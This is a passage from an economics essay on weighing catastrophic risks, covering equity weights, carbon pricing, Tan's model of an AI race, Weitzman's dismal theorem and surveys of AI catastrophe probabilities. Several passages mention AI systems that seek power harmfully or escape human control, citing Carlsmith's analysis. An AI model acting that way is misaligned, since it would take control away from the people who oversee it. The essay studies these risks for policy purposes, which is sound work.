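Germany uses equity weights for its official social cost of carbon, and Britain allows them in cost-benefit analysis. Under the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, US agencies could choose whether to use them, but the revision lasted little more than a year. Prest and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US government had never used them in a cost-benefit analysis. Most American analyses now put no price on carbon, so the question of whether to weight its damages rarely arises.

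Researchers are also using equity weights less often. Zito Guerriero and colleagues found that almost 40% of studies published between 2000 and 2005 with new estimates of the social cost of carbon used some kind of equity weight, compared with fewer than 5% of those published between 2020 and 2025.

Many economists reject weights because taxes and transfers can help the poor more cheaply. Suppose a rule costs a person on the median income $100 and brings $40 to someone on half that income. With an η of 1.4, the $40 counts as about $106, so the rule passes. But if the government instead taxed the first person $100 and gave the money to the poorer person, the poorer person would probably receive more than $40, even after administrative costs and some loss of incentive to work. On this view, analysts should choose the policies with the largest total gain and leave redistribution to the tax system.

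A cheaper transfer helps the losers only if it takes place, so this objection is good within a country that does redistribute but poor for climate change or AI. No world government taxes Americans to compensate Bangladeshis, and foreign aid is small compared with the losses at issue.

Critics also say that weights are political. A minister who wants a stricter climate rule could choose an η of 2, and one who wants a weaker rule could choose 1, which changes the result more than sixfold. This is a fair reason to fix η in advance for every agency and to publish the unweighted result as well. But the unweighted result isn't neutral either, since counting a subsistence farmer's dollar the same as a banker's is also a judgment about whose losses matter.

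### Models that freeze the present distribution

If a climate model divides the world into regions and maximizes total welfare with an η above zero, its best plan includes enormous transfers from rich regions to poor ones, because a dollar does more good in poor regions. Modellers who wanted advice about emissions regarded these transfers as unrealistic and looked for a way to exclude them.

Many of them, including Nordhaus in RICE, the regional version of DICE, used what economists call Negishi weights, after the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi. These weights apply to each region's welfare rather than to its dollars, and they favor the rich. The weight is c^η, where c is the region's consumption per person, and it cancels the c^(−η) that makes an extra dollar matter less to the rich:

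c^η × c^(−η) = 1

If each region's welfare is weighted so that an extra dollar counts the same everywhere, moving money between regions brings no gain in the model. With an η of 1, a region ten times as rich gets ten times the weight on its welfare. This weighting in effect assumes that today's distribution of income is already the best one.

DICE needs no such weights, because it has only one region and uses average world consumption. A loss to the poor therefore counts no more than an equal loss to the rich. Both kinds of model still use η to discount the future. Relying on them thus means treating inequality as a reason to do less for richer descendants but not as a reason to do more for poorer people alive today. A modeller may have good practical reasons to leave out transfers, but it is hard to find an ethical principle that supports this combination.

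### Who pays for climate policy

Equity weights must apply to the cost of a policy as well as to the damage it avoids. Precaution can be hard on the poor, since low-income households tend to spend a larger share of their income on fuel and electricity. Suppose a government charges $50 a tonne for carbon dioxide. A household that earns $20,000 a year and is responsible for 10 tonnes pays $500, or 2.5% of its income. A household that earns $200,000 and is responsible for 40 tonnes pays $2,000, or 1%.

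How the government uses the revenue can reverse this. If it divides the $2,500 equally, each household receives $1,250. The poorer one then has a net gain of $750 and the richer one a net loss of $750, though both still save $50 for each tonne they avoid emitting. If the government instead uses the money to cut taxes on profits or high incomes, the economy may grow a little faster, but the poorer household stays worse off.

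Here the compensation is easy to pay, and the policy may not survive without it. France dropped a planned fuel tax increase in 2018 after the yellow-vest protests. But compensation does not guarantee support. Canada returned most of the revenue from its federal fuel charge to households and still ended the charge for consumers in 2025.

The conflict is sharper between countries. A poor country that relies on coal may spend a larger share of its income than a rich one to pay the same carbon price, and more expensive electricity could slow the growth that would protect its people from heat, disease and bad harvests. Rich countries grew by burning fossil fuels without paying a carbon price, and they caused much of the warming so far.

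DICE's best path has the same carbon price everywhere because this minimizes the total cost in dollars. With equity weights, the cut that costs the fewest dollars may reduce welfare the most. If avoiding a tonne costs $40 in a poor country with a weight of 25, the weighted cost is $1,000, five times that of a $200 cut in a rich country with a weight of one. The best arrangement is for the rich country to pay for the $40 cut, since its people can better afford it. The Paris Agreement provides for climate finance, but Zito Guerriero and colleagues doubt that enough money will ever arrive to justify ignoring the weights.

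### A company's sum, a country's and the world's

An analyst has to decide whose losses to include before deciding how to weight them. Economists say that people have standing if their gains and losses enter the calculation. Prest and colleagues note that giving foreigners standing can change the American social cost of carbon by a factor of ten, and that weighting their losses can change it by about as much again. An official using the same climate science could therefore arrive at roughly $19 a tonne by counting only Americans, $190 by including foreigners, or $1,300 by also weighting their losses.

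The argument for counting only domestic damage from emissions is that American taxpayers and consumers pay for American rules, and their government answers to them. But narrow domestic estimates usually leave out the ways damage abroad can reach Americans, through trade, migration and war. Americans also suffer from emissions in China and India, so they benefit if those governments count American losses. The United States can hardly expect them to do so if it counts only its own.

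Suppose the world consists of ten identical countries that each suffer a tenth of the damage from emissions. A tonne that does $190 of harm worldwide costs the emitting country only $19. Using DICE's formula for the cost of cutting the last tonne and its backstop price of $515, a country that counts only its own losses cuts emissions by 13%. If all ten counted the world's losses, they would cut by 54% and all be better off. But each would do better still if the other nine cut by 54% while it stopped at 13%. This free-rider problem arises for any protection that also covers those who don't pay for it, including the asteroid defense that Chevalier discussed.

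AI could create an even wider gap between a private calculation and a global one. Suppose a system has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone on Earth. A company worth $1 trillion expects to earn $100 billion from it. The company's home country of 330 million people expects to gain $1 trillion in total, and the whole world expects to gain $1.5 trillion. The national and global calculations value each life at $10 million, while the company counts only the effect on its own value.

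| Who does the sum | Gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $100bn | $0.1bn |
| Its home country | $1,000bn | $330bn |
| The world | $1,500bn | $8,200bn |

The company and the country would go ahead, but for the world the system's costs far exceed its benefits. If the analyst valued lives by what people in each country can pay, at an assumed world average of $1.5 million per life, the global loss would drop to about $1.2 trillion and the system would pass. Valuing poor people's lives less therefore makes it easier to justify putting them at risk.

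### A race in which the disaster cancels out

In that example, a careful government could still hold its companies back, but competition between governments may remove that restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, such as the United States and China, that can each deploy a very powerful AI first. Deploying costs I. With probability p, the system causes a disaster that costs each rival L. Otherwise, the leader wins a prize worth V and, in the simplest version, the follower wins nothing.

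leader's payoff = (1 − p)V − pL − I

follower's payoff = −pL

A rival prefers to lead if the upper payoff is larger. The loss pL appears in both, so it cancels, and the condition is

(1 − p)V > I

The size of the disaster has dropped out of the decision. Suppose that deploying costs $1 trillion and p is 10%. The smallest prize that justifies deployment then depends on who is deciding:

| | Disaster costs each rival $100tn | Disaster costs each rival $200tn |
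|---|---|---|
| A rival in the race | $1.1tn | $1.1tn |
| A developer with no rival | $12.2tn | $23.3tn |
| A planner for both countries | $23.3tn | $45.6tn |

With a prize of $10 trillion, each rival would deploy first even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens this range without slowing the race. This is unlike nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can hope to avoid the war, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back.

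A developer's beliefs about its rival can make matters worse. If a developer thinks its own system has a 10% chance of disaster and its rival's has 12%, leading appears to save it 2% of $100 trillion, or $2 trillion. That is enough to justify deployment even if there is no prize. The same calculation would encourage restraint if the developer thought its rival's system was safer, but developers seldom seem to believe that.

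The cancellation depends on a strong assumption, which is that the rival will certainly deploy if you don't, and at the same level of risk. Let q be the probability that it would. Holding back then exposes you to an expected loss of only q × pL, and the condition for deploying becomes

(1 − p)V > I + (1 − q)pL

If q is 90%, the smallest prize worth racing for doubles to $2.2 trillion, and if q is 50%, it rises to $6.7 trillion. The size of the disaster matters again once there is some chance that both sides will hold back. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can stably choose safety if the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins and his describes a race already under way. In practice, the decision therefore depends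 on how likely each side thinks the other is to stop, which cannot be determined from either model.

Tan's main remedy is private liability, which would impose a loss only on the deploying side. The developer would post collateral before deployment and forfeit it for releasing a system without independent safety certification. A penalty due only after an existential catastrophe would be useless because nobody would be left to collect it.

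Tan calculates that the collateral must equal 2L, or $200 trillion in the example, to make a rival as cautious as the planner. In his equation, the developer loses the money only if disaster strikes, but in his description it loses the money for any uncertified release, whether or not harm follows. Under the rule he describes, 2pL, or $20 trillion, is enough because the penalty doesn't depend on a disaster. This is still far more than any company could post. Tan accepts that full collateral is unrealistic for the worst disasters, but argues that a partial amount helps. A $1 trillion penalty for any uncertified release would raise the smallest prize worth racing for from $1.1 trillion to $2.2 trillion.

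Liability also has to apply in both the United States and China. If only the United States imposed it, an American company would wait for certification while a Chinese one could still deploy at $1.1 trillion. Free-riding is again a problem, because each government would prefer the other to accept the restraint.

Sharing the prize reduces the gain from winning the race. In the example, the follower has little reason to hurry if it would receive 48% of the prize anyway. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a binding promise to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. He also recommends inspections, because a rival that sees the other side is years from deployment can wait, although learning that the other side is close might set off a final sprint. In his model, a smaller AI disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

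### Who gains from AI and who is exposed

Both sides in Tan's model bear the same loss, but the gains from AI may be very unequal even among the winners. Suppose an AI system adds $300 billion a year to its owners' income and lowers other people's wages by $200 billion. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the owners gain $100 billion more than the workers lose. If the owners consume $200,000 a year and the workers $50,000, an η of 1 gives each dollar of lost wages four times the weight of a dollar of profit. The weighted losses then far exceed the gains, unless the owners actually compensate the workers.

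A government can tax a technology's owners to compensate the workers it displaces, but only if it has the power to tax those owners. When a call center in Manila closes because of software from California, the lost wages are in the Philippines and the profits are in the United States. The Philippine government has no vote on American safety rules or how an American company tests its systems, yet its citizens are fully exposed to any global disaster. Strict precaution could also harm them by delaying medicines or teaching tools that would do the most good where doctors and teachers are scarce.

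It would be wrong to assume that they would all choose more caution if someone asked them. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds that poorer people should rationally accept more risk for faster growth than richer people do. In his simple model, another year of AI-driven growth is worthwhile if

h × v < g

where h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth in consumption, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. For an average American, v is about 6. It rises with income, because extra consumption brings a rich person little while death would still take everything. With growth of 10% a year, his formula gives these limits on the risk worth accepting:

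| Consumption | Highest yearly risk if η = 1 | Highest yearly risk if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| US average | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Twice the US average | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The disagreement between rich and poor is slight with an η of 1 and large with an η of 2. But the formula doesn't work for the very poor. With an η of 2, it assigns no value to the lives of people who consume less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Much of humanity lives on less than that, so we can't use the formula to work out what risks those people would accept.

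The table also assumes that everyone's consumption grows by 10%. If the owners of AI take most of the gains and consumption grows by only 1% for the person at half the US average, that person should accept a yearly risk of at most 0.4% when η is 2. This is about half the limit for someone four times as rich who still gets the full 10%.

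## Working with small and doubtful probabilities

Jones's formula gives the highest yearly risk worth accepting, but using it requires estimating how much risk AI poses. Any estimate of that risk, or of how many people would die, is partly guesswork because such a disaster has never happened.

The worked example assumed that every disaster kills 10 million people. If the disaster instead struck a country of 100 million, and one disaster in ten killed everyone there while the rest still killed 10 million, the average death toll would be 19 million. The rule would still lower the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points, so its benefit would rise from $300 billion to $570 billion. More than half of that, $300 billion, would come from lowering the chance that everyone in the country dies, which is only 0.1% even without the rule. No data could show that the right share is one in ten. The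 benefit would be $327 billion if the share were one in a hundred, and $840 billion if it were one in five.

How much the rare cases matter depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. If a disaster that kills ten times as many people is ten times less likely, large and small disasters add equally to the expected loss. If it is only five times less likely, each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much as the last, and the total depends mostly on the largest disaster that the analyst includes. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. The bell curve is thin-tailed, since this probability falls faster than exponentially.

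### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, whose work on uncertain discount rates appeared above, argued that ignorance itself produces fat tails. The "dismal theorem" in Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, has four steps:

1. Let c be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let y be its logarithm, so that a very negative y means ruin. The values of y follow a bell curve, but nobody knows its spread.
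2. An analyst estimates the spread from n past observations, starting from a prior belief that rules out no value. A number k describes how strongly that belief counts against large spreads. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible gives a forecast whose tail shrinks only as a power of y, roughly |y|^−(n+k). More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it shrink exponentially.
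3. One more unit of consumption is worth c^−η, which equals e^(−ηy). This value grows exponentially as y falls.
4. The expected value of one sure extra unit in the future is the product of the value in step 3 and the probability in step 2, added up over every y. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the sum is infinite.

Weitzman did not accept the theorem's literal implication that people today must give up nearly everything to secure one extra unit of consumption for the future. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he called infinity "a side show" that had distracted people from the real problem, which is that the answer depends on assumptions nobody can check.

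He illustrated this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fitted a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed curve to the same evidence, so that both gave a 50% chance of more than 3 °C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5 °C. The chance of more than 10 °C was below one in a million under the thin-tailed curve and 1.4% under the fat-tailed one, a difference of a factor of 20,000.

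### Is the tail really fat?

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions. He also objected that Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity. If the studies are even partly independent, combining them gives a narrower range than any one study does, so averaging their upper limits overstates the chance of very high sensitivity. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used ice-core records to argue that sensitivity cannot be much above 12 °C.

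Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the objection about averaging by pointing out that the studies use different models and methods, so they are not repeated measurements of one quantity. Weitzman added that even if Nordhaus's correction cut the chance of extreme climate sensitivity from 5% to 2%, he would still find it disturbing. Later evidence supports Nordhaus on this point. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very likely that sensitivity lies between 2 and 5 °C.

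Millner shows that a very high climate sensitivity also takes longer to have its full effect, so warming by any given date may be bounded even if the eventual warming is not. But a limit on warming does not by itself limit the loss, because consumption could fall to zero well before the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If there is any chance of consumption falling to zero, the expected loss is again infinite for any η of 1 or more.

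Nordhaus therefore looked at losses directly, using declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how quickly declines become rarer as they get deeper. With a tail of roughly the thickness he found, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption would be infinite only if η were at least 4, well above the usual values of 1 to 2. This is useful evidence about wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, but weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because in every one of those disasters the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

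A later statistical test found similarly mixed support for Weitzman's result. According to *Testing the dismal theorem*, estimates of the social cost of carbon from two of three widely used climate models do not support the result, while estimates from the third do when the discount rate is low.

Millner also questions the prior belief in step 2. Another standard way of representing ignorance leads to a thin tail, and no evidence shows which of the two suits future consumption. So the fat tail is an assumption too, though no less supported than a thin one.

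### Where to cut the tail

The more damaging reply concerns step 3. An extra dollar may be worth a great deal to someone close to starvation, but it is hard to see why it should be worth an infinite amount. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) showed that if the dollar's value has an upper limit, its expected value is finite even when the tail is fat.

In Pindyck's simple model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level. He compares a thin-tailed forecast with a fat-tailed one, both of which give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5 °C. Suppose that η is 2 and that an extra dollar stops gaining value once warming reaches some cutoff. His formulas then give the following expected values for an extra dollar in the future, where a dollar in a world without warming is worth 1:

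| Cutoff | Consumption left at the cutoff | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 11% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10 °C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15 °C | 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30 °C | 3% | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| None | – | 13.0 | infinite |

The first row supports Pindyck's further claim that a thin tail can justify more precaution than a fat one, because the thin tail puts more weight on moderately bad outcomes. The fat-tail column supports Weitzman. Moving the cutoff from 8 °C to 30 °C multiplies the fat-tail answer by two and a half, whereas almost any cutoff gives nearly the same answer with a thin tail. No one has observed how people value a dollar when 90% or 97% of consumption is gone.

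Weitzman's own cutoff uses the value of a statistical life. Let v be the value of avoiding the catastrophe as a multiple of a year's consumption, and p its probability. With η at 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove the risk is

p × v / (1 + p × v)

For a single person, v is roughly 100. For the end of civilization it is presumably higher, and Weitzman tries 1,000. At that value, a 0.5% chance of catastrophe justifies giving up 83% of consumption. The share would be 33% if v were 100 and 98% if it were 10,000.

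People's everyday behavior shows that v is finite. They drive to work and take dangerous jobs for modest extra pay, which they would not do if they regarded death as infinitely bad. Nordhaus adds that societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would be prohibitively expensive. Weitzman accepts that people make such trades but argues that these reflect how people value their own lives, not the survival of everyone at once. Millner also warns against inferring society's view from small budgets for asteroid defense. When a danger threatens everyone, a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total, even if no individual regards the catastrophe as infinitely bad.

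Other economists, including Larry Karp, have pointed out that an infinite value for the first extra unit does not imply an unlimited budget. If people can set aside a guaranteed reserve for the future, the worst case no longer leaves anyone with nothing, so adding to the reserve has only finite value. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone could guarantee such a reserve in a climate catastrophe.

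The infinite result therefore fails, because refuting it requires only a limit on how bad the loss can be, and people's own choices imply one. Weitzman's practical warning still holds, at least where the chance of near-total loss is a few tenths of a percent or more. An analyst who leaves out those outcomes has also chosen a cutoff, but hasn't disclosed it.

### Several catastrophes at once

Governments face more than one such danger and cannot assess each separately if the precautions are expensive. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed this in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), which is about choosing among threats such as nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses and climate change.

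Take five independent catastrophes. People would give up 20% of their consumption permanently to avert any one of them, and averting it costs 15% of whatever consumption remains. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. With η at 2, Martin and Pindyck's rule gives these results for averting several together:

| Number averted | Most that people would pay | Cost | Net gain, share of consumption |
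|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 27.8% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 38.6% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 47.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 55.6% | −0.2% |

The best choice is to avert two of the five catastrophes. Averting all five is slightly worse than averting none, even though each project passed its test when judged alone. Paying for some projects leaves people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. The payments also come out of a single income, so people who would give up 20% of it for any one project can't give up all of it for five.

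This is a problem only for large costs. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of American GDP a year, which is too little to affect other spending. But if Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP for AI safety were right, spending that much would leave much less for pandemics and nuclear risk. At that scale, analysts need to compare combinations of precautions.

### When the calculation may be wrong

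Experts sometimes calculate that a risk is far too small to matter. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that such a number is usually too low, because the calculation itself may contain a mistake. Let A mean that the calculation is sound. The full probability of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if A) × P(A) + P(disaster if not A) × P(not A)

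Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion risk of disaster, but one such calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster when the calculation is flawed is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. Making their figure more precise would barely change the total risk.

Mistakes of this kind happen. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. Ord and his co-authors used the rate at which journals retract papers to argue that a flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic.

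Their main example is particle colliders, and their argument also applies to the Brookhaven collider. It passed Parson's test at CERN's upper limit for the risk, with an expected loss of $10 million against a benefit of $400 million. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion. At that value, if one such safety calculation in a thousand is flawed, the collider would stop being worthwhile once the chance of disaster, given a flaw, exceeded about 1 in 1,500.

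Few physicists would put the probability that high. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and the stars at enormous energies for billions of years without destroying them. This evidence for the collider's safety doesn't rely on the same theory, and if two arguments are independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Posner's $600 trillion figure is more doubtful, since it values each life at only about $100,000. At $10 million per life, the expected loss would be about $1 billion using CERN's probability, which is an upper limit rather than a best estimate, and the collider would fail the test even if the physics were sound.

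The argument matters most when the estimated risk is much smaller than the chance of a mistake in the estimate. If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk can't be much lower in absolute terms, but it could easily be much higher. An estimate of 5% could be wrong in either direction. If an AI company claimed to have shown that a system's chance of escaping human control was below one in a million, the first question would be how often such arguments turn out to be wrong.

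### Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

People can check forecasts of dangers that recur. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance, the forecasts deserve some trust. For a rare danger, the record only loosely limits how high the probability could be. After 80 years without a nuclear war between major powers, a yearly chance of anything from zero to nearly 4% is still statistically plausible. A catastrophe caused by AI systems more capable than people has no comparable record, so most published probabilities of one are opinions.

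*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the best-known large survey of AI researchers. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues responded. Asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years, they gave a median of 5% and a mean of about 14%. An expected-loss calculation needs the mean, because expected loss is proportional to the probability, but relatively few high answers raise the mean well above the median.

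"Disempowerment" might leave everyone alive, so multiplying the respondents' percentage by the world's population and the value of a statistical life would overstate the cost of the deaths. Respondents presumably also allowed for the safety measures they expected governments and companies to take, so their answers don't give p₀, the probability without a new policy. The answers also give no information about p₁.

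The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked another group for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. This is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the chance cannot be higher than for AI in general, but the median answer was twice as high, at 10%.

Only about 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey. The organizers gave few hints about the content in their invitations, to avoid attracting mainly people who were already worried, but nobody knows what the others would have answered. If all of them had answered zero, the mean would still be about 2%. This limits how much nonresponse could have inflated the mean, but it does not show that the respondents were good forecasters, since knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at predicting their effects on society.

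Skilled forecasters give much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The institute also found that ordinary respondents gave a few percent when asked for a percentage, but less than one in a million when asked for odds and shown examples of rare events. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Both groups underestimated the technology, but superforecasters did so by more. That is a reason to trust their low extinction estimates less, though it is only a partial test, because predicting AI's mathematical ability differs from predicting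 whether capable systems will kill people.

Discussion hardly narrowed the gap. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week debate that the same institute organised between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

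Another approach is to divide the catastrophe into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probabilities of six conditions that would all have to hold by 2070, such as that building advanced AI systems becomes feasible and that some of them seek power in harmful ways. Multiplying his six numbers gives about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The steps help readers see where they disagree with him, but the result is still imprecise. If each of the six probabilities were 10 percentage points lower, the product would be 1.6%, and if each were 10 points higher (capped at 100%), it would be about 13%.

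Some researchers now combine such scenarios with insurers' methods. Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, set out one version in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For a cyberattack, analysts estimate the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and the damage from each success. They then ask experts how much a particular AI system would raise each number, and run simulations to see how uncertainty in the estimates affects the total. Suppose that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. An AI system that doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3% would increase it to $300 million.

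This improves on asking for a single probability of doom because later data can correct each part. It works best where insurers and police already record losses. No such records exist for a system that escapes human control, so the starting frequency is again an opinion, and the simulation can only show how uncertain that opinion is.

### The fanaticism objection

If an analyst multiplies probabilities by losses and puts no limit on the losses, a large enough loss can justify spending any amount to prevent it, however improbable it is. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the utility function in the dismal theorem, they should spend the money whether the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000.

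Most people find it absurd to give up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* why this is hard to avoid. Suppose you can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 99.9% chance of saving 10,000. The gamble looks better, and so does each further trade that slightly lowers the probability and multiplies the number of people saved by ten. After 10,000 such trades, you have given up a certain rescue for a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of saving an unimaginable number of people. To avoid this result, you have to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

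One way to keep tiny probabilities of enormous harm from dominating a decision is to limit how much value any outcome can have. Beyond some point, saving ten times as many lives would then count for almost nothing extra, which seems callous toward the additional people. Another way is to ignore probabilities below a threshold, but the result then depends on how the analyst groups the risks. Regulators who ignored any risk below one in a million would approve each of 1,000 laboratories that had a one-in-10-million chance of causing a pandemic, although together the laboratories would create a risk of about one in 10,000.

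Ordinary cost-benefit analysis mostly avoids fanaticism by counting only people alive today. At $10 million each, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. Removing a one-in-a-trillion chance of that loss is worth $80,000, so the analysis would not recommend giving up the world's income to do it. Fanaticism becomes a serious threat when the analyst adds trillions of possible future lives, as in the earlier example of a policy that reduces the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Nobody can tell whether a policy with such a small effect reduces the risk or increases it, and an increase of that size would do as much harm as the intended reduction would do good.

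A probability of 5%, or even 0.12%, is not tiny, so it doesn't justify dismissing concern about AI as fanaticism, as people sometimes do. Drivers wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. The objection does apply when a measure's supporters can claim only a minute effect on the risk and rely on the size of the future to justify it.

### Making a decision anyway

Break-even analysis is especially useful when experts disagree about a probability as much as they do about AI. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, a loss of $3,400 trillion at $10 million each. A safety program that costs $100 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. People who start from the sceptics' 0.12% and people who start from the worried group's 20% could both reasonably support the program, because it would need to remove about 2.5% of the risk on the first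 estimate and less than 0.02% of it on the second.

To be worth its cost, a $10 trillion measure has to lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points. That is more than twice the total risk the sceptics estimate, so they would reject the measure even if it eliminated the risk entirely. The worried would accept it if it removed 1.5% of the risk they estimate. The dispute about the probability therefore matters a great deal in deciding on expensive measures, but very little when a measure is cheap.

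When two inputs are doubtful, a table of ranges is more informative than a single best estimate. In the worked example, these are the benefits of the $200 billion rule for different effects on the risk and different shares of disasters that kill the whole country:

| Cut in the chance of disaster | No disaster kills everyone | One in ten does | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | $50bn | $95bn | $275bn |
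| 0.1 points | $100bn | $190bn | $550bn |
| 0.3 points | $300bn | $570bn | $1,650bn |

The rule passes in every column if it works as well as its supporters claim, but if it is a third as effective, whether it passes depends on the worst case. Officials should know that before they decide. Analysts should also give reasons for the ends of a range, because an analyst who is free to widen it at will can make any policy look wise or foolish.

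Reporting the tail separately shows the same dependence in one line. Of the $570 billion benefit, $270 billion comes from disasters that kill 10 million people and $300 billion from those that kill everyone. Since the rule costs $200 billion, it passes even if an official gives the worst case no weight. If it cost $400 billion, it would pass only because of the worst case.

Nordhaus suggests testing for this by moving the cutoff outward. A planner who sets building rules for the worst earthquake in 100 years can repeat the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years and then in 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault settles at around 100 meters, the planner can stop. If it keeps growing, from 200 meters to 400 and then 1,000, the analysis hasn't produced an answer, and the planner has to decide openly how extreme an earthquake the rules should cover.

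## Deciding when to set a safety limit instead

Regulators can set a safety limit even when a calculation has no stable answer. They have three broad procedures to choose from. They can weigh every cost and benefit, as in the worked example. They can fix a limit and find the cheapest way to meet it, which Phillips-Robins calls cost-effectiveness analysis. Or they can forbid an activity until its developers show that it is safe.

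The same facts can lead to a different decision under each procedure. Suppose a new technology would bring benefits of $600 billion but might cause a disaster that kills 10 million people, a loss valued at $100 trillion. One regulator weighs the benefits against the risk, another allows the technology only if the chance of disaster is at most 0.1%, and a third forbids it until its developers show that the chance is below 0.01%.

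| Option | Cost of safeguards | Chance of disaster | Benefits minus costs and expected loss | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $0 | 0.3% | $300bn | Nobody |
| Basic safeguards | $50bn | 0.2% | $350bn | The regulator who weighs everything |
| Strict safeguards | $200bn | 0.1% | $300bn | The regulator with a 0.1% limit |
| Ban | – | 0% | $0 | The regulator who wants proof of safety |

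If these probabilities are right, the limit gives up $50 billion compared with the best option, and the ban gives up $350 billion. But if every probability were twice as high, weighing everything would favor strict safeguards, and if they were more than four times as high, it would favor the ban. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate on AI, the worried and sceptical groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. Someone who prefers a limit or a ban can therefore accept the arithmetic but distrust the probabilities. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes such cases as a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis, but adds that decision science has no agreed substitute.

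### From Rio to a ban on superintelligence

The Rio declaration only rules out one excuse for delay. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions even when the science is unsettled, and for the proponent of an activity to "bear the burden of proof". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, critics often misread this as a demand for absolute certainty. The burden usually requires developers to demonstrate safety only up to some threshold, so somebody has to choose a limit even under a rule of "forbid until shown safe".

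Other versions of the precautionary principle concern how much evidence of harm to require before acting. Scientists try hard to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist, but a regulator may prefer a few false alarms to missing a poison. Toxicologists already take this approach when they set a limit for people, usually by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100.

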